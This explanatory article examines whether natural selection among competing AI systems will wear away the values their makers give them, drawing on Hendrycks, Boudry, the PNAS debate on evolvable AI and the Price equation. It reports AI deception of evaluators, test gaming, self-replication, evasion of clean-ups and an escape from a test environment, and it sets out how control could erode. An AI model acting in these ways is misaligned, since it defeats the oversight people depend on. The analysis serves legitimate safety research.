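# Competition and Cooperation Among Future AI Systems, and the Limits of Human Influence on Their Values

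## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Competition and cooperation among AI systems is a topic in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause harm and how people might prevent it. Much of the field's work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Researchers often consider this problem for one system at a time. But if developers succeed, at least roughly, and their systems then share the world with many others built by other people for other purposes, it is unclear whether the goals they chose would still matter after a long period of competition and cooperation among the systems.

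The systems in question are mostly AI agents, which are programs that take a goal and act on it over many steps, for instance by writing and running code or directing other programs. Agents already work in large groups. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that 10,000 of them had found a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which settled one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, as Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Live Science described the ensuing dispute over how the company had reached the result so quickly in *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. Those agents all worked for one company on one problem, and a population of agents with different owners and rival aims is a harder case.

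Seed values are the goals and dispositions that people deliberately give to early AI systems, and that later systems may inherit. For example, in *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and write that the document plays "a crucial role" in training. Even if Claude turned out exactly as they hoped, that would not settle what its distant successors will be like, or how much of the world's computing power will run them.

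### The argument in six lines

1. The world will contain many advanced AI systems, and no single one will control the rest.
2. These systems will differ in how well they gain resources, above all computing power. The variants that gain more will spread.
3. This process will shape how AI systems treat one another: when they fight, when they trade and which promises they keep.
4. People cannot forecast in any detail what forms this competition and cooperation will take.
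5. People cannot take part in the coordination as peers. A peer is a party with whom others can make binding deals, because it keeps pace with them, they can verify what it will do, and it has something worth having to offer.
6. So the seed values that people choose now will govern the long run only in part.

The first three lines describe a pressure that acts on AI systems whatever their makers wanted. The conclusion does not follow from these lines alone, because people might still be able to steer AI systems under that pressure. If people could forecast the result, they could choose seed values that would lead to a good outcome. If they could bargain with AI systems as peers, they could correct the course later. The premises about forecasting and peers are meant to rule out these two possibilities. To the extent that either remains possible, seed values or other kinds of human influence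 matter more.

The premise that many AI systems will coexist is an empirical forecast that could turn out to be wrong. The premise that successful variants spread is true by definition if a variant's success means the rate at which it leaves successors. The argument still needs evidence that AI systems differ in lasting, heritable ways that affect how much computing power they get, and that people are not choosing which systems succeed on other grounds. The speaker in the Foresight Institute's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* disputes this part of the argument and compares the evolution of AI to the domestication of dogs, which humans bred to be friendly and obedient.

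Whether selection affects how AI systems deal with one another is also an empirical question, though much of the reasoning comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Some processes may be unpredictable however much anyone knows about them, while others may be hard to forecast only because people lack data. Whether humans count as peers of AI systems is partly an empirical question about how fast and reliable humans are compared with machines, and partly a conceptual one about how slow or opaque a party can be before it stops being a peer.

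"Only in part" could mean anything from seed values settling almost everything that matters, with competition settling the details, to seed values having almost no lasting effect. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describes a future near the second extreme in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). In a scenario he labels speculative, the "intentions of the original human design will quickly become irrelevant". Between these extremes, some seed values might last because they happen to help the systems that hold them. Others might fade after tipping the whole population into one stable pattern of behaviour rather than another. That would be a large and lasting influence even if no later system held the original values.

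### Selection, fitness and equilibrium

Natural selection can act on things that are not alive and have no genes. Hendrycks tests for it using three conditions set by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they derive from (biologists call this heredity and Hendrycks calls it retention), and some variants must leave more successors than others (differential reproduction). When all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes whether or not anyone intends it.

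Suppose two firms adapt the same model to manage customers' savings, and one makes it cautious while the other makes it bold. Each firm then builds its next version from the last. If customers move to the bold version in large numbers, it will run on more servers, and rivals will start to imitate it. Financial agents will then have become bolder overall, although nobody set out to make them so.

The fitness of a variant is the rate at which it leaves successors. For AI, a workable measure is how much computing power its copies and descendants receive, since a program that nobody runs does nothing, however many disks hold a copy of it. A lineage is a line of AI systems that pass on a shared design, training recipe or policy. Small differences in fitness between lineages can add up quickly. Take one lineage that uses 99 per cent of the computing power and a rival that uses 1 per cent, and let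 the rival's holding grow by a factor 10 per cent larger than the leader's in every generation. After *n* generations the ratio of the rival to the leader is

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

which passes 1 at the 49th generation. By the 97th the former leader has less than 1 per cent. The calendar time depends on how long a generation lasts, and Hendrycks points out that several generations of AI could fit into a matter of minutes. The sum does assume that the rival's advantage stays the same throughout. In nature it often shrinks as a type becomes common, because other species adapt to it, and then the two can go on living side by side.

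So it would not be enough for most early AI systems to have good values if the exceptions had a lasting advantage. Much then depends on where that advantage comes from. In a breeder scenario, humans decide which AI systems to copy, as farmers do with cattle, and a system gains by pleasing them. In an ecosystem scenario, the open environment, rather than people, determines which systems spread, and pleasing people helps a system only if it brings in resources.

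In game theory, an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour from which no party gains by departing alone. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. An outsider who knew only that all drivers want to arrive alive could not work out which side a given country uses. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. In an arms race, each side may do worse by disarming alone, although both would rather have spent the money on something else. So even someone who knew everything each AI system wants might not be able to predict how a population of them will behave, and well-meaning systems could settle into a pattern that none of them likes.

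### One dominant AI or many

Selection requires a population of AI systems. Many writers on AI risk have assumed that no such population will exist, because a single system will improve itself so fast that it leaves all others behind and takes control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a single agent or unified order powerful enough to prevent any serious competition. Some writers call the expectation of a singleton "AI monotheism" and the expectation that many systems will continue to coexist "AI polytheism".

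A singleton can protect whatever values it starts with because nothing can outcompete it, so the alignment of that one system matters more than anything else. If many systems compete, each aligned system can protect its values only to the extent that it can keep up with the others.

Hendrycks tells a story for each case. In the first, a fictional laboratory named OpenMind finds a simple recipe for human-level intelligence. Its researchers are trustworthy, and they sell the recipe so cheaply that nobody else bothers to develop a rival, so their intentions shape nearly every advanced AI. Hendrycks thinks this is highly improbable. In the second, many companies adapt AI agents to their own purposes, some with strict constraints and some with loose ones. They hand over more and more decisions to the agents to keep up with competitors, and eventually AI systems develop the next AI systems with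 little human say.

He has fairly ordinary reasons for expecting many systems. AI systems have spread and improved step by step, and he sees no reason to expect one to leap from incompetence to mastery of everything. Several systems can work in parallel. Armies, companies and private users want versions for their own needs, and varied groups tend to make better decisions than single experts. These are decent reasons to expect many agents, but weaker reasons to expect many independent powers, which the argument depends on. OpenAI's 10,000 mathematicians were not independent of one another, and one company or government could run millions of specialised agents under a single policy.

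Anyone who expects many independent powers to last must therefore show that no system will race ahead of the others, and that the long trend towards larger cooperating units, from cells to animals and from tribes to states, will stop short of a single unit. AI systems may be much better than people at merging and at keeping agreements, in which case many separate systems could agree to form a singleton.

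The underlying dispute is about whether the far future will turn out as it does because somebody wanted it that way, or because selective forces favoured an outcome that nobody was aiming at. The answer affects what is worth studying today. If intentions will shape the outcome, there is reason to study how agents reason, how machines could learn human values and which values are worth having. If selection will shape it, economics, evolutionary theory, bargaining and the governance of competition are more relevant.

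Human intelligence has changed the planet enormously, and many things happen shortly after some capable person decides that they should. But biological and cultural evolution explain much about which creatures and ideas are common now, and the present world looks more like a marketplace than like one decision-maker. The evidence for deliberate action is strongest over years and decades, and the evidence for selection is strongest over much longer spans. That is some reason to take selection seriously when the question is about the long run, but not a decisive one, because no creature in evolutionary history could copy its own goals exactly into its descendants, and a computer program might be able to.

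### From Butler to Hinton

People began to apply Darwin's theory to machines within four years of *On the Origin of Species*. The English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius on 13 June 1863 in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life alongside plants and animals. He wrote that "subservience to the use of man" had played the part of natural selection among machines, so his letter is an early description of a breeder scenario.

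Butler still expected machines to overtake humanity, but he thought they would treat people kindly. People look after their horses and dogs because they depend on them, and machines would depend on people to build, fuel and repair them. This dependence, and with it their reason to be kind, would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves. He thought people would help them reach that point because "man's interest lies in that direction". He ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and argued that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. It is hard to know how seriously he meant the proposal.

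Computers gave machine reproduction a plainer meaning, since a program can copy itself. Farmer and Belin wrote *Artificial Life* (1990) two years after a computer virus had halted computing at many American universities and laboratories. They predicted that within fifty to a hundred years human-designed organisms would reproduce and evolve away from their initial form, and they thought economic incentives made this unavoidable. This evolution would be fast because a designer can write any improvement straight into the next generation, whereas an animal cannot pass on what it learned or the muscles it built up. At first humans would do the rewriting, for commercial ends, and later the organisms would be able to rewrite themselves.

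Farmer and Belin also came close to the idea of seed values. They wrote that people would give artificial organisms their form and inborn drives "at the outset, at least", and that qualification is roughly the conclusion of the modern argument. They still wanted people to act early, and they worried most about self-reproducing weapons, which people might be unable to dismantle even after everyone had agreed to do so. Such things were then far off, as their own example of computer viruses shows. The viruses of 1990 had lineages and changed over time, but mostly because programmers changed them, and random alterations nearly always broke them.

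*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes what Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, calls multipolar traps, which apply to people and institutions as much as to machines. Several parties compete for one thing, such as profit, and one of them gains an advantage by sacrificing something else they all value, such as clean water. The others must do the same or fall behind. In the end, they have all lost the clean water and none is ahead. Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", in effect a benevolent singleton, that would be devoted to human values and powerful enough to stop such contests. But he also writes, in a passage reproduced in the reading notes *Notes From Moloch*, that perfect coordination from above risks a Stalin, while freedom from all central authority leaves people stuck in every trap.

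Hendrycks applied these ideas to the AI industry in 2023. He argues that competition among companies and among armed forces may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that the most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. In his view, a few careful developers cannot prevent this outcome, because less careful ones will outcompete them, but worldwide coordination could prevent it by ending the competition.

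Hendrycks's position fits awkwardly with the premise about forecasting. He thinks people can predict some basic traits of future AI systems without knowing how they will work, just as astronomers predicted eclipses before anyone fully understood gravity. Someone who accepts both his case and the premise has to say that people can predict the broad traits but not the arrangements that AI systems reach among themselves. That view is coherent, but it is narrower than the claim that nobody can know anything about the matter.

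Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has brought the idea to a much wider public. Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, heard it in Hinton's Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024. In Gardels's paraphrase, competing superintelligences (AI systems far smarter than people) will undergo survival of the fittest. The one that grabs the most resources will be the smartest, and the most powerful will win out over the rest. On this view, a world with many AI systems would eventually become a world with one.

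Hinton's more recent version shifts the competition to the companies building AI. As Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, Hinton told an audience in New York that rivalry between bands of chimpanzees had left humans loyal to their own group and nasty to outsiders, and that the race between companies to build the smartest AI would likewise lead to beings that "aren't nice" towards people. In this version, companies do the selecting, and Hinton thinks they could still select for something better. He said people can still make AI systems that care about them, but hardly anybody is putting effort into it.

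The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that researchers are not creating beings. He sees language models as a kind of interactive fiction, trained to predict what real beings would say. If he is right, this matters much less to the evolutionary argument than to the question of whether AI systems experience anything, because Lewontin's conditions concern variation, inheritance and numbers of successors, and something with no inner life, such as a virus, can meet them.

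## Are AI systems subject to natural selection?

Today's AI systems meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, at least loosely. Cars, phones and dogs do too, so meeting the conditions is weak evidence about how AI will turn out. Most of the disagreement is about who or what selects AI systems, and whether people could lose that role.

### Variation, inheritance and copying

AI systems vary because companies train different models, release several versions of each, and let customers adapt them with their own instructions, data and tools. In living things, variation begins largely as copying errors, which are rare. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich cite a rate of at most one mutation in ten billion base pairs of DNA per generation. Computer files are normally copied exactly, and a stray error seldom improves anything, so engineers introduce nearly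 all the variation among AI systems on purpose, or write programs that do it for them.

AI systems can inherit traits in several ways. A company can reproduce a model exactly by copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It can also train new weights with much the same recipe, meaning the architecture, data and training methods. Or it can train a new model on the outputs of an older one, a method called distillation, which passes on behaviour without copying any weights. Developers also reuse the code around a model, which gives an agent its tools and memory, from project to project. These methods may not preserve the same traits. Exact copies of the weights keep a model's dispositions intact, whereas reusing a recipe might reproduce its programming skill but not its politeness.

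Companies mostly decide which variants leave more successors, considering what customers will pay for. In some research the choice is automatic. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) lists several systems that generate variants of programs or agents, test them and build on the best. One of these is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their own code. As Boudry explains in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the system picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result on SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. Agents that score well produce offspring. Variation, heredity and differential reproduction are all present, and no person judges the individual agents. But people chose the tests, and Boudry thinks that is enough to make them the selectors.

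### Competition as the selector

Hendrycks accepts that humans oversee AI development, but argues that competition limits which decisions they can make and still stay in business. Suppose a company's AI has produced good advertisements for a year from detailed human descriptions. The company can save money by asking for a new campaign and leaving the rest to the AI. Overseers who have gone months without correcting anything stop checking. Firms with weaker designs then copy stronger ones.

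The same pressure applies to the rules users give their agents. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law". If the extra options bring in business, the looser rule will spread.

On this account, selection happens at two levels. People choose which AI systems to use, and competition determines which of those people and organisations succeed. A cautious manager can choose a cautious AI, but she may lose customers to competitors who don't.

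Hendrycks's argument is stronger on copying than on loosened rules. Firms clearly imitate successful designs. Whether looser constraints win business on balance depends on what customers, courts and regulators punish, and Hendrycks illustrates this step with a hypothetical scenario. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition has pushed the other way, because the pressure to release new models has also given companies a reason to build better alignment tools, and models have scored better on alignment tests over time. This is some evidence against Hendrycks, but its strength depends on how well the tests measure alignment.

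### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". To show that selection applies to AI, he uses Lewontin's conditions, which cover a farmer's cattle as well as wild animals. To predict selfish AI, he relies on what tends to happen in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether the conditions hold, but think it is crucial to the result. Dog breeding, for example, involves variation, heredity and differential reproduction, but people have used it to make many breeds meek and obedient rather than selfish, by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding.

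This objection draws on the idea of "Darwinian spaces", which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith developed in 2009. Evolution by natural selection comes in degrees, and the dimensions of a Darwinian space measure how closely a population resembles the textbook case. They include how faithfully parents' traits reach their offspring, whether small changes in design tend to have small effects on success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Many populations are marginal cases. An empire can grow at its neighbours' expense without reproducing, and most computer viruses reproduce without mutating.

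AI also differs from the textbook case. Engineers may replace a whole design at once, whereas animals mostly change in small steps. Companies borrow from one another, so features move between lineages. Most importantly, the people involved know what they want and can often guess what a change will do before they make it. Boudry and Friederich think the choice among variants matters more than where the variants come from. For example, a breeder who keeps only tame animals will end up with tame animals even if every mutation is random.

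Departing from the textbook case doesn't necessarily make evolution slower or safer. Bacteria also borrow genes from distant lineages, which is one way they become resistant to antibiotics. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Rob Brooks compares this to an AI system that works out what it needs in order to replicate, then finds code that meets that need. Such a system would not have to wait for a lucky mutation.

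People's foresight is also limited. Darwin described an intermediate case, "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Buying AI is similar. A customer knows what she wants from an AI system this year but may have no view on how fifty rounds of such purchases will change AI systems in general. Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can have unintended results but deny that this makes it blind selection. They may well be right about the label, but competition could still cause seed values to be lost without anyone intending it.

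People may also direct evolution at the wrong target. Lo and Zhao study this with a simple model in which each member of a lineage chooses action *a* with probability *f* and action *b* otherwise. In every generation the environment rewards *a* with probability *p* and *b* with probability 1 − *p*, and those who chose the wrong action leave no offspring. Everyone faces the same environment, so a lineage that always chooses *a* dies out the first time that *b* is the right choice. The fastest-growing lineage hedges, with *f* equal to *p*. Any other lineage loses, per generation, an expected amount of logarithmic growth equal to

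*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

which is zero when *f* equals *p* and roughly quadruples when a small gap between them doubles. If *p* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.5, the loss is 0.082, and the lineage falls behind the best one by about 8 per cent a generation.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways of closing the gap. Under Darwinian evolution, each individual's behaviour is fixed, so the population improves only as better-adapted individuals become more common, which can take arbitrarily long if they are very rare at the start. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, so improvement doesn't depend on rare individuals becoming more common. Under agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. This is the fastest of the three if learning is effective enough.

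Suppose the test rewards *f* = 0.5 when the right answer is 0.7. Producing more variants gets the lineage to 0.5 sooner, so its test scores keep improving while the 8 per cent loss remains. Natural selection acts on real outcomes and can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. In the model the right behaviour also makes a lineage grow, but in reality the two could differ, and selection would then favour growth regardless of what people had wanted.

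### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a standard work in biology. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think such systems may emerge soon. They coined the terms "breeder scenario" and "ecosystem scenario". They accept that the breeder scenario is less dangerous, but doubt that people can keep AI in it.

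Müller and colleagues take some of their evidence about ecosystems from computer experiments. The best known is Tierra, by the ecologist Tom Ray, in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how shorter programs that copied themselves faster appeared first. Then came parasites that needed other programs to reproduce, followed by parasites of the parasites and defences against them. Nobody had designed these strategies, and the programs were far too simple to have plans. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* makes a similar point about the rabies virus, which has no intelligence but still manipulates mammals. Müller and colleagues therefore think that the ability to go on evolving is a more important threshold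 than human-level intelligence.

They also argue that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of a program are running, and one in ten thousand has a heritable trick for hiding. A clean-up misses every copy with the trick and deletes 99.9 per cent of the rest. About 1,100 copies survive, and 9 per cent of them have the trick. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the clean-up runs again, 99 per cent of the next survivors will have it.

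This is a good reason to think an ecosystem scenario would be hard to reverse. But the calculation starts with copies that already reproduce on their own, so it can't show that AI is about to reach that point. To argue that it is, Müller and colleagues rely on research trends such as evolutionary searches over prompts and models, learning rules that improve themselves, and agents that deploy themselves.

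Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026), and PNAS published a condensed version of his case in July as *Domesticated, not feral*. He agrees that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing them, but he disagrees about how close this is. Biologists usually treat a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and say that it "goes feral" when it escapes that control. Boudry argues that AI has always been domesticated by this criterion. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, but he sees it as a breeding programme with human-made tests. He and Friederich say explicitly that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army could breed AI for lethality, as people have bred dogs for fighting, but the danger would then come from what the breeders wanted.

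Boudry is fairly relaxed even about feral AI. He expects something like the history of computer viruses, a long arms race in which neither side wins for good, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But computer viruses are a poor guide to programs that could rewrite themselves. His own paper with Friederich lists most viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they do not mutate, whereas self-rewriting programs would.

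In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, breeders will inevitably have to judge them by their outward behaviour ("phenotypic" evaluation), which makes it hard to test for rare catastrophic failures. They add that current AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They do not attribute this ability to evolution, but they say it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. They want regulators to act before the science is settled, because the worst outcomes that experts take seriously include the collapse of society.

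In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that this kind of precaution also harms people. Opposition to nuclear power left people breathing fossil fuel smoke, and opposition to genetically modified rice left children short of vitamin A. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may call for special treatment. On testing, he replies that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits, and that they domesticated dogs without knowing anything about genes or embryos.

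The two sides also disagreed about the original paper's reference to a coming "Wuhan moment". Boudry pointed out that the ancestors of the COVID-19 virus had been through hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, while AI has been through none. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew the routes by which such diseases arise and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry is right about the history, but it only helps explain what AI systems are like now and is weak evidence about how quickly they could change.

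### How far the comparison with dogs holds

Anyone can copy and modify an AI model whose developer has published the weights. Müller and colleagues argue that when thousands of users and hobbyists do so without central direction, the result looks more like ecology than selective breeding. Boudry replies that it is still selective breeding when thousands of people do it. Countless people also made separate decisions about medieval crops and dogs, and dogs developed in many directions as a result. He thinks a variety of selectors makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type.

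Having many selectors pushes a population in different directions only if the selectors want different things. Shepherds, hunters and lapdog owners wanted different traits in their dogs. AI companies also serve a variety of customers, but nearly all of those customers would like AI that is cheaper, more capable and less in need of supervision, so their choices push these traits in the same direction.

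Müller and colleagues add that selection happens at several stages. A company may select a model for docility, then a platform may select it for engagement and a criminal for skill at attack. Boudry says these are still human purposes, like the tobacco companies' purpose in making cigarettes addictive. This is a fair point about who is responsible, but the original developer's seed values can disappear under selection by other people just as they can under blind selection.

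The comparison with animal breeding is weaker when the trait being selected is intelligence. According to Müller and colleagues, farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which don't affect whether people can control them, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may. This overlooks dogs, which were often bred for docility. But unlike dog breeders, AI developers are also trying to produce systems that understand how they are developed.

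Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which have become far stronger than any grandmaster and no harder to control. But a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and Boudry and Friederich write in their own paper that developers are widely expected to have strong incentives to build AI systems that have one, because such systems will be more powerful. Such a system might work out what its evaluators are looking for and behave accordingly. Boudry and Friederich respond that it would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from.

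This is a reasonable reply to the evolutionary argument, but it is weaker as reassurance about testing, because a system can do well on a test for the wrong reasons without having selfish aims. Lo and Zhao point out that evolutionary algorithms are known for exploiting the criteria people use to evaluate them in ways nobody intended.

Rare failures also matter more in AI systems than in dogs, because a bad dog bites a few people, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaw. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A trial of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the flaw. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks a day, the failure will happen about a hundred times daily. Boudry is right that breeders normally don't understand the inner workings of what they breed, but dog breeders never had to rely on their judgement at this scale.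 Unless the flaw helps the model or its recipe to spread, however, it is a reason to distrust the developers' tests, but it does not show that the model is evolving or that developers have lost control of its reproduction.

If people did lose control of AI systems, some effects of breeding might remain. One reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs, though more aggressive than pets, are still more likely to lick people than to bite them. Feral AI would likewise start with whatever traits people had bred into it.

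### What selection acts on

Eric Drexler, a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, has a different objection to the comparison with living things. In a passage that Boudry quotes, he says that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that face survival pressures. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its outputs score better, and researchers then reuse the architectures and procedures that gave good results. Drexler adds that one AI product may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and then stop, which would leave no lasting individual whose survival could matter.

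Boudry uses this to argue that language models don't deceive in the biological sense. The genes that give a moth false eyes on its wings spread because the false eyes fool predators, but he says a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend at all on whether it fools anyone.

The objection is a good one against treating AI programs as wild animals, but it doesn't rule out selection. Genes are also only parts of organisms, and they persist by building bodies that survive and reproduce, which is why those bodies have drives. Similarly, a training procedure persists if its models pass tests and earn money, so the dispositions of whole systems affect which procedures companies reuse. A model that misled its evaluators into approving it would get more computing power than one that failed openly, and its training procedure would be more likely to shape the next model. Boudry expects companies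 to retrain any model they catch doing this, and they have strong reason to, but models that escaped detection would keep the advantage.

There is a feedback loop, but for now it depends on the approval of developers and customers. That gives much more reason to expect AI systems that are good at winning approval than systems that resist being shut down.

### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

Everyone in the PNAS exchange treats AI systems as a population separate from people. Rainey, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers whether people and AI could merge. Things that once reproduced separately have become parts of a new individual before, as when ancient microbes joined to form the complex cell and single cells joined to form bodies. In Rainey's view, new ways of storing and passing on information are not enough for such a transition. It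 also requires a new, higher-level unit for selection to act on.

A person and an AI device could become a single unit of natural selection if parents copied the contents of their devices to their children's devices. The pairs would then vary, pass on both halves and leave different numbers of descendants. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that growing dependence on each other could lead humans and AI in this direction. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* lists early signs that Rainey and Hochberg see. AI already influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can have, and people may find it increasingly hard to manage without it. In one possible future, humans would supply energy and reproduction, and AI would handle information.

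This would considerably change the argument about seed values. An AI system whose line continued only through its human partner's children would do better when those children did well, whatever values its makers had given it. The idea is speculative, as Rainey and Hochberg accept, and the difference in timescales counts against it. Companies replace models within months or a few years, while a human generation takes decades, and copying a model doesn't depend on a human birth. As long as AI has these faster ways to spread, selection among AI systems will outpace selection among human-AI pairs. Rainey and Hochberg also warn that AI might start to undergo Darwinian evolution by itself, with unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable results.

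### Where things stand in late 2026

The breeder scenario describes late 2026 much better than the ecosystem scenario does. People decide which models to train and release, and they set the tests even where the search is automatic. The breeding is rather loose, however, because many breeders compete, judge mostly by outward behaviour, and can't recall weights once they have published them.

A reader who disagreed with Boudry argued that the line between domesticated and feral had collapsed, citing an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was certainly a failure of containment, but an escape does not yet establish a wild population, and the reader's account doesn't include any lasting descendants.

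Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators can't do much with the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine both a model and the whole system around it. Some signs of a change to an ecosystem are fairly clear. Copies would keep running after their owners had tried to delete them, and would obtain computing power that no one chose to give them. Later copies would differ from earlier ones and pass the differences on. The variants that spread would be the ones best at getting computing power, whether or not anyone liked them. Any one of these signs could result from an accident or a crime, but all of them together would amount to an ecosystem.

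People could also lose their role as breeders without any AI system escaping, if AI systems inside a company came to set the tests and choose their own successors. Boudry and Friederich rightly say that this evolution would not be blind, because the AI systems would have foresight, but that foresight would no longer be human. The change could happen gradually, as staff approved more and more of the systems' choices without examining them, and it would be harder to spot than a program that had escaped onto the internet.

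## What traits would selection among AI systems favour?

Even if selection acts on AI systems, it could spread many different traits. Breeders can select for docility or ferocity, and natural selection has produced both oak trees and tapeworms. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfishness among AI systems. His lecture slides on his 2023 argument count helping one's relatives as selfish too. An AI's relatives would be the systems that share much of its design. He expects self-preservation, deception and power-seeking to spread because they help a system's information survive and multiply.

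The claim that selection favours selfish AI systems is close to true by definition if "selfish" only means "good at spreading". An AI that spreads through hospitals because it reads scans well is selfish in this sense, since it propagates its own information, but nobody is worse off. The claim is substantive only because Hendrycks adds that selfish behaviour harms others. He then has to show that AI systems that gain computing power by harming others will do better than those that gain it by being useful. His main reason is that a population of altruists is unstable, since a selfish newcomer can immediately exploit them. That is a good reason to expect some selfish agents, but it does not show how common they would become.

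In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen could not see why Hendrycks relied so heavily on a verbal argument when evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. He wanted a model that made two assumptions. The first was that people, at least early on, will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. Cowen doubted that most people want ruthless assistants any more than they want ruthless employees. The second was that people can use principal-agent contracts, which economists study as a way to get good work from someone whose effort is hard to observe. For example, an owner can charge a manager a fixed fee and let him keep the remaining profit, which rewards him for doing the job well. In theory this works perfectly if the manager doesn't mind risk. If he does, he will work less hard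 than the owner would like, but usually still a fair amount.

Researchers published several models in 2026 that partly meet Cowen's request. They mostly take up his assumption that people choose the AI systems they like, and leave out contracts.

### The Price equation

Much of the mathematics of selection builds on an equation that George Price worked out in the early 1970s. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris derives it in a few lines in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026). It gives the change in the average amount of any trait from one generation to the next:

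*z̄*(*t* + 1) − *z̄*(*t*) = Cov(*f*/⟨*f*⟩, *z*) + Σ *s*ₙ(*z*′ₙ − *z*ₙ)

Here *z*ₙ is the amount of the trait in type *n*, and *z̄*(*t*) is the population's average in generation *t*. *f* is the fitness of a type, and ⟨*f*⟩ is the population's mean fitness. *s*ₙ is the share of the next generation that descends from type *n*, and *z*′ₙ is the average amount of the trait among those descendants.

The covariance, or selection term, is positive when systems with more of the trait tend to leave more successors than average, and negative when they tend to leave fewer. The sum, or transmission term, measures how far successors differ from the systems they come from, and is zero if every copy is faithful.

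Suppose two lineages are equally common, one with fitness 1.2 and the other with fitness 1.0. Only the fitter lineage has a self-serving trait, such as a habit of overstating its own results. If the trait is scored as 1 when present and 0 when absent, its average is the share of systems that have it. Mean fitness is 1.1, so carriers produce 0.6/1.1, or 54.5 per cent, of the next generation, and the selection term is 0.045. If copying is faithful, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After ten generations the ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, and the share of systems with the trait has risen from 50 to 86 per cent.

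If developers retrain each new generation and this removes the trait, along with its advantage, from one carrier in ten, the transmission term in the first generation is −0.055, which slightly outweighs selection. The share of carriers falls to 44 per cent after ten generations and eventually settles at 40 per cent. If retraining removes the trait from one carrier in five, the share falls to 18 per cent after ten generations and continues towards zero. The threshold for eliminating the trait is one in six, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. A selfish trait with a large, permanent fitness advantage can therefore still disappear if people can detect and remove it fast enough.

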